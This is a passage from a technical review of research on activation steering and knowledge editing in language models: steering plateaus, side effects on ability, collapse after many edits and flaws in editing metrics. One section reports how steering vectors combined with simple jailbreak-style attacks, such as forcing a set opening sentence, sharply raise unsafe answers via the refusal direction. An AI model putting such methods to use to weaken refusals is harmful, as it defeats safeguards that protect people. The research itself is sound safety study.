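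In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that even h₃, which carries the signal in the small network, fails the test. Removing the null-space component of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

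This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a unit vector. With the vector rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because with only one output both remainders point along the output weights. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 result are stronger. The patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that the log-odds can halve when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average preference was much larger, about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the log-odds would reduce it to about 6.5 to 1. That is a real effect on the model's predictions, even if it seldom changes the top choice.

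### Activation plateaus

Real models often respond to steering roughly like max(0, α − 3), with little effect until the steering strength α passes a threshold. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early activations in GPT-2 Small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, a step 0.68 times as long as the activation. Artificial random activations had no such plateau.

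Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one prompt's activation to another's and measured the output at 50 evenly spaced points. They used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The output typically changed little near either end and jumped in between. The jump was sharper in larger models and after longer training. Untrained models responded almost linearly. Gemma was an exception to the pattern.

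In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. Holding those blocks' outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The blocks' sensitivity to their inputs rose sharply at the plateau's edge. A curvature matrix measured in the middle of a plateau will not show this rise.

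Steering takes fairly long steps to visibly change a model's text. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations 20° towards femininity and 30° towards poverty. These rotations are steps of 0.35 and 0.52 times the activation's length.

They also measured how far they could push activations in six models before the output changed substantially. For directions taken from contrasting prompts, they had to push further along a mixture of two than along either one alone. They describe this with an exponent p, which is 2 if mixtures need no extra push. The median p was 2.30 for these directions and 2.02 for random ones. If the output is equally sensitive to two directions, a p of 2.3 means that an even mixture needs a push only about 5% longer than either direction alone.

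Single directions differed far more, with the divergence varying by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive ones. A matrix like M can represent such differences, provided it describes the model at the distance that steering reaches.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) describes steering as moving an activation from one low-sensitivity region, or basin, to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving only the activation of the reply's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to say why the sky is blue.

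They then steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, choosing the steering strength for each token to land at the least sensitive point of the next basin. The table gives the share of tokens that still came out in a language other than Chinese.

| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Next basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
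| Best possible for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning one overall strength. Using the basins added a small but statistically significant gain, though much of the gap to the best possible result remained.

### Side effects on ability and refusal

Moderate steering usually reduces general ability only slightly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering at strengths of 1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by a couple of points, while large strengths made the model's writing worse. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the largest fall in accuracy was 7 points, for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU.

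Models lose more ability when a method steers too hard or too often. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points when steering towards honesty, because it also steered neutral text that needed no correction. The same method largely preserved ability when steering towards compassion. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same strength settings applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of a two-billion-weight model as at layer 22, and the text became incoherent. By the quadratic formula, a push 2.5 times as long increases the loss by 6.25 times as much, although the change of layer may also have contributed to the incoherence.

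*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses a broader test with eleven measures, including MMLU, fluency, social bias and truthfulness. It steers towards 500 concepts and, for each one, uses 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Twenty questions leave a standard error of up to 11 points for a single concept, so the suite can measure a method's average effect on truthfulness much more precisely than the effect of one vector. It also averages the eleven measures, so a 55-point loss on one would change the average by only 5 points.

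Steering can change how often a model refuses much more than it changes general ability. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models towards traits such as openness or self-awareness and gave them 100 harmful requests. When the requests were made plainly, steering typically changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. When they were combined with simple attacks, such as making the model begin its answer with a set sentence, steering raised the share by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

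The effect depended mainly on how closely the steering vector aligned with the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. For the set-sentence attack, the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the effect between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. A cosine ignores length, so differences in the vectors' lengths can't account for much of the variation in the other five models.

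Curvature can't explain this result either. The cost ½α²vᵀMv is the same for v and −v, but Li and colleagues measured the difference between steering forwards and backwards. That difference comes from slopes and other odd-order terms, which the quadratic cost omits.

Removing the part of the vector along the refusal direction consistently reduced the effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that this doesn't fully restore safety, so its method learns a direction to remove instead. Developers may also be able to anticipate such effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others, across 67 behaviours and three models, and could rank the side effects in advance.

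### How much depends on curvature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the best separation of curvature from size in *FishBack*. They compute the Gauss-Newton matrix G for the activation at one layer, then look for the vector v that produces a required change in a concept's score with the smallest vᵀGv. This vector is proportional to G⁻¹q, with some regularisation, where q is the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest. This is ROME's approach with G in place of the key covariance.

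They tested it on three verb changes, such as "run" to "runs", and compared it with steering straight along q. Both versions had to give the new verb form the same probability. They measured damage by the divergence among all the unrelated tokens.

| Model | Median divergence along q, relative to FishBack | Share avoided by using G |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.30 | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.79 | 44% |
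| Qwen3-8B | 2.45 | 59% |

To first order, the vector along q is the shortest that produces the required change. FishBack's vector is normally longer and still does less damage, so its advantage must come from its direction. But steering along q did better in about 30% of the Llama cases. The results for the two larger models also cover only early and middle layers, and Wang and colleagues measured next-token predictions instead of arithmetic or refusals.

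Researchers can control for the size of a push by using random vectors of equal length, but the result depends on how they draw those vectors. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that random directions matched to the activations' covariance generally changed the predictions more than directions drawn evenly from the whole space. GPT-2 therefore seems less sensitive on average to directions it rarely uses than to common ones, although dormant directions are exceptions. Heimersheim later lost confidence in an earlier finding that directions between real activations are unusually sensitive, because the choice of random baseline might explain much of the effect.

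The benchmark losses are harder to divide between size and curvature. The incoherent text at layer 24 and the collapses at high strengths suggest that size is responsible, but changing the layer or method could also change the curvature. Adding covariance-matched random vectors of equal length at the same layer and tokens would show how much a push of that size lowers MMLU performance, regardless of its meaning. Comparing vectors of that length with high and low values of vᵀMv would then isolate the effect of curvature.

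## Collapse after many edits and the tests that miss it

The effects of an update's size and direction are also hard to separate when thousands of edits ruin a model. One explanation is the size of the total update, which keeps growing. Another is damage to the strongest components of the edited weight matrix. Both matter for deciding whether flat directions cause the collapse.

### Updates that keep growing

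Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave an early version of the size account. When they edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, one edit changed 10% of the weights in the edited matrix by more than 17% of their original value, and 15 edits changed 52% of them by that much. Other researchers later found a fault in ROME's code that lets a single edit break a model, and this fault may have enlarged some of these changes.

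RECT, a method for reducing the side effects of editing, keeps the 40% of entries in each update with the largest relative change and sets the rest to zero. It preserved over 94% of editing performance and reduced the damage to summarisation and question answering, though not reliably to sentiment analysis. But setting small entries to zero hardly shortens an update. If four entries are 10 and six are 1, zeroing the six reduces the update's Euclidean length only from 20.1 to 20.

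In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 and tracked the norm of each edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The norm grew to more than ten times its original value under MEMIT and to about twice its original value under AlphaEdit.

A larger matrix produces larger outputs, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Before editing, layer 8 supplied about 1% of the combined length of all the vectors added to the stream. After the edits, it supplied 7% under AlphaEdit and almost 40% under MEMIT, where the five edited layers together supplied 85%. Later layers rescale the sum of these vectors before using it, so a larger share for the edited layers shrinks the contribution of the rest. Suppose an edited layer adds a vector of length 1, and the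 rest of the network adds one of length 10 at right angles to it. When the sum is rescaled to length 1, the rest of the network's component is 0.995. If the edited layer's vector grows to length 40, that component shrinks to 0.24. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", because it helps a new fact override the other layers' contributions.

The editor ENCORE makes two changes to MEMIT. It ends the search for each new value as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable, and it adds a penalty on the length of the update. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3, MEMIT's efficacy was 49.7%, which is no better than chance on this test. Early stopping alone raised it to 65.8%, the penalty alone to 85.7%, and both together to 88.8%.

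ENCORE's penalty adds a multiple of the identity to C in MEMIT's formula, which shortens the updates and also reduces the editor's bias toward directions with small eigenvalues. Because the updates are both shorter and less concentrated in flat directions, this result doesn't show that length alone was the problem.

### A feedback loop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the growth accelerates. They use the identity in place of C, so that an edit changes the output for its own key k and leaves the output for any key at right angles to k alone. If the edit replaces the value v_old with v_new, then

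‖W_after‖² = ‖W_before‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖².

The matrix's norm therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In their measurements, a larger norm made the editing method produce longer new values, and the new values lengthened faster than the old ones. Each edit then multiplies the squared norm by roughly the same factor. If that factor were 1.001, the norm would be 2.7 times as large after 2,000 edits and 12 times as large after 5,000. The norms they measured in Llama-3 and GPT-J did grow almost exponentially.

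This derivation does not depend on flat directions. If the identity replaces C, edits are no longer biased toward rarely used directions, but the matrix still grows.

Liu and colleagues' remedy rescales every new value to the typical length of new values in the unedited model. They tested it on all 20,877 CounterFact edits, made one at a time, and every other editor they tested declined clearly. On Llama-3, the remedy's efficacy was 98.0%, compared with 51.0% for MEMIT and 66.3% for AlphaEdit. Locality fell from 89.8% before editing to 60.4%, so the edits still disturbed many neighbouring facts.

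This supports the size account better than ENCORE's results do, because rescaling the value doesn't change the input directions an edit uses. For a given key, the edit still acts along C⁻¹k\*. The model can evidently take thousands of edits along those directions if the values written there stay short.

*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) argues that several recent editors keep working after many edits because of a normalisation step they share. According to its theory, the step keeps the norms of later updates stable and makes the updates nearly orthogonal, so their sum grows slowly.

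But size can't be the whole explanation. AlphaEdit only doubled the norm in Llama-3 over 10,000 edits, yet the model's general knowledge collapsed over the same number of edits in Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction.

### Damage to the dominant singular directions

A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each component takes the part of the input along vᵢ, scales it by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that sequential editing ruins a model by corrupting the dominant components, which are those with the largest singular values.

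To find which parts of the weight matrices support general ability, researchers rebuilt feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B from only the few largest components, which make up the top 5% of the summed singular values. The model kept 62.6% of its original performance on four language-understanding tasks. However, most of these tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that originally scored 80% could keep 62.5% of its score by guessing. The result is still informative because badly damaged models score close to zero on such tasks.

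Next they divided the components into ten groups with equal sums of singular values and added random noise of the same total length to the input directions of one group at a time. The noise did great harm in the top two groups and almost none in the bottom three.

This test may have measured something close to curvature. When noise of length ε is spread evenly over a set of input directions vⱼ, the average squared disturbance to the layer's output is ε² times the mean of vⱼᵀCvⱼ, which is the average curvature along those directions given the key covariance C. The dominant components could be fragile just because ordinary keys point along them.

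Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3 in 20 rounds. Editing success and general ability remained stable for about ten rounds but had collapsed by the twentieth. By then the leading singular vectors were almost at right angles to the original ones. The dominant part of the matrix, taken as a whole, changed sharply only after about round 15, well after performance had begun to fall. The individual vectors turned more gradually, so they could have contributed to the earlier decline.

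Growth alone can also make singular vectors appear to turn. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and edits add 20 to the second entry. The dominant direction is now the second coordinate, at right angles to the old one, although the edits did not change the first entry.

The remedy, REVIVE, writes each update as a weighted sum of the products uᵢvⱼᵀ and deletes every term whose input or output direction is among the dominant ones. It works with any editor that changes weights. The table gives efficacy on Llama-3 after 10,000 edits. PRUNE is an editor that limits the largest singular value of the update.

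| Editor | CounterFact, alone | CounterFact, with REVIVE | ZsRE, alone | ZsRE, with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 62.3% | 95.6% | 0.1% | 83.5% |
| PRUNE | 60.0% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 56.6% |
| RECT | 60.2% | 92.7% | 0.0% | 84.2% |

Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their performance on general language tasks. Without REVIVE, performance had fallen to almost zero by 3,000 edits with MEMIT and RECT, and by 8,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

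PRUNE fails even though it limits the size of updates. Liu and colleagues argue that this doesn't count against the size account, because such limits still let the editor write ever longer values.

REVIVE also prevents most of the growth in the norm. In one GPT-J matrix, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE and to 163 with it. REVIVE's success therefore supports both accounts equally well. Shortening MEMIT's updates to the length of REVIVE's, without deleting any component, would distinguish between the two accounts.

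In the same measurements, the norm rose almost 200-fold while the sum of the weights' absolute values rose less than sixfold, so at least half of the final squared norm must lie in about 0.1% of the weights. MEMIT may have kept writing along a few key coordinates that are barely active on the reference text, as one would expect from C⁻¹, but the measurements don't show which weights these are.

### Singular directions and curvature directions

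A singular value measures how strongly a layer responds to an input direction, while curvature measures how much the loss changes when that response changes, so curvature also depends on the data and the later layers. Let W again have diagonal entries 10 and 1, and let the keys have covariance diag(0.01, 4). The first coordinate is the dominant singular direction, but keys rarely point along it. Changing its weight by 0.1 causes an average squared disturbance of 0.0001, compared with 0.04 for the same change to the other weight. Doubling W would double both singular values without changing either disturbance.

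In a trained network, the directions with small singular values probably overlap with the low-curvature directions. Weight decay shrinks weights that act on unused inputs, so the larger singular values remain in directions that the data use. Merullo and colleagues' deletion experiments also support this, since removing the small singular components reduced recitation about as well as removing the low-curvature ones.

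The two accounts are compatible. Early edits lie mostly in flat directions and do little harm. As the total update grows, its effects on ordinary keys grow too, even if each key has only a tiny component along the edited directions. An update of length 21,000 can still cause a root-mean-square disturbance of 21 along a direction where C has an eigenvalue of one millionth. MEMIT's penalty doesn't prevent this in sequential editing, because it applies to each new update separately rather than to the total.

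Flat directions therefore explain the collapse only in part. The growth can occur without any preference for them, and keeping the value vectors short lets a model keep working through long runs of edits. But calling a direction flat encourages an editor to keep using it, even though the loss stays flat only for changes up to some size.

### Facts that share a subject

Locality tests were poor at detecting this damage because many of them check facts that the edits are unlikely to affect. CounterFact's tests keep the relation and change the subject. For instance, after an edit to the location of the Eiffel Tower, they might check the location of the Louvre.

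In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial facts about 200 entities and 50 relations, then edited the models with ROME. After an edit, the models retained at least 99% of the other facts with the same relation, but between 17% and 57% of the other facts about the same subject, depending on the model.

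Facts beginning with the same name share a key, so ROME makes the same change R to all of them. A locality test on the Eiffel Tower's architect or height would therefore reveal much more than one on the Louvre.

Edits to well-connected subjects had the widest side effects. In networks of facts where a few entities have many connections, as in real life, the rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the loss of accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94. Some of this correlation follows from the number of facts alone, because if an edit mainly damages facts about its own subject, it can damage more of them when the subject has more. In five of the six models, edits that moved the subject's internal representation further tended to do more damage. Facts were more vulnerable if their relation resembled the edited one.

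### Scores that supply the answer

Editing scores have also overstated how often the new facts took hold. Suppose the target answer is "New York City" but the edited model would begin with "Los". The usual scoring method supplies "New" and checks whether the model predicts "York", then supplies "New York" and checks for "City". The model can score two thirds for an answer it would never write. The method also stops at the length of the target answer, so nonsense after "City" isn't penalized.

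Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these choices in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built a test from three sets of ordinary questions and applied six editors to Llama-2-7B-Chat, correcting one wrong answer at a time. When the model had to answer unaided, it was right 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. Two methods scored only 1.2% and 21.6%, which lowered the average. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

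Their step-by-step comparison on Llama-3-8B shows which changes lower the scores. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, same prompt as the edit | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
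| Language model grades the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered scores the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Some of this may reflect a base model's tendency to keep writing, whether or not it has been edited.

In Yang and colleagues' sequential tests with 1,000 edits, ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on all three models. They scored at most 11.4% under the usual evaluation method, so that method would also have revealed the collapse. Its main fault is that it overstates how well weak edits work.

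An edit can also pass these tests while the old fact remains in the model. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put text about the old answer before the prompt. When that text was a Wikipedia summary, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit and 52.8% after MEMIT, although both editors had 100% efficacy. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers built the test from cases where such prompts had worked. They traced the old answers partly to attention heads in later layers, which these editors don't change.

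Evaluations of remedies for collapse need the same scrutiny. The CounterFact efficacy figures for ENCORE and REVIVE require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. Both papers measured general ability with MMLU and five short classification tasks, but did not test arithmetic or code, which edits based on Wikipedia damage much more than they damage general knowledge.

### Searching for unexpected changes

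A fixed test can detect only the changes its designers thought of. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use language models to look for unexpected ones. They group prompts by subject and collect free-form replies from the original and the changed model. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.

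A second language model then tries to identify, using the hypothesis, which model wrote new replies from the same group. The hypothesis counts as validated if the scores separate the models better than chance, after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. As a check, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one hypothesis from prompts on other subjects identified the persona.

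They applied the method to Llama-3-8B after only ten ROME edits, and to a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Prompts | Hypotheses | Validated, ten ROME edits | Validated, Harry Potter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0 |
| BOLD, openings for testing social bias | 50 | 37.3 | 10 |
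| TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

After the ten edits, the model's text often drifted to Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. According to one hypothesis, the model turned entertainers into political figures. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edits seem to have affected unrelated text. The model also tended to treat prompts as questionnaires and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test of the same personality traits, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change.

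These descriptions of how the models differ are less certain than the fact that they differ. A hypothesis passes if it helps to tell the models apart, even if parts of it are wrong, and the summary of common themes had no separate statistical test. The willingness to justify harm could be a by-product of less coherent writing. Ten edits about other places would show whether the political drift depends on which facts are edited.

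The search costs about nine cents per hypothesis, or $18 for all 200. If a prompt reveals a difference, developers could add it to the reference data for the next edit. But the method examines typical replies, so it can miss rare failures. None of the three prompt sets tests arithmetic or code.
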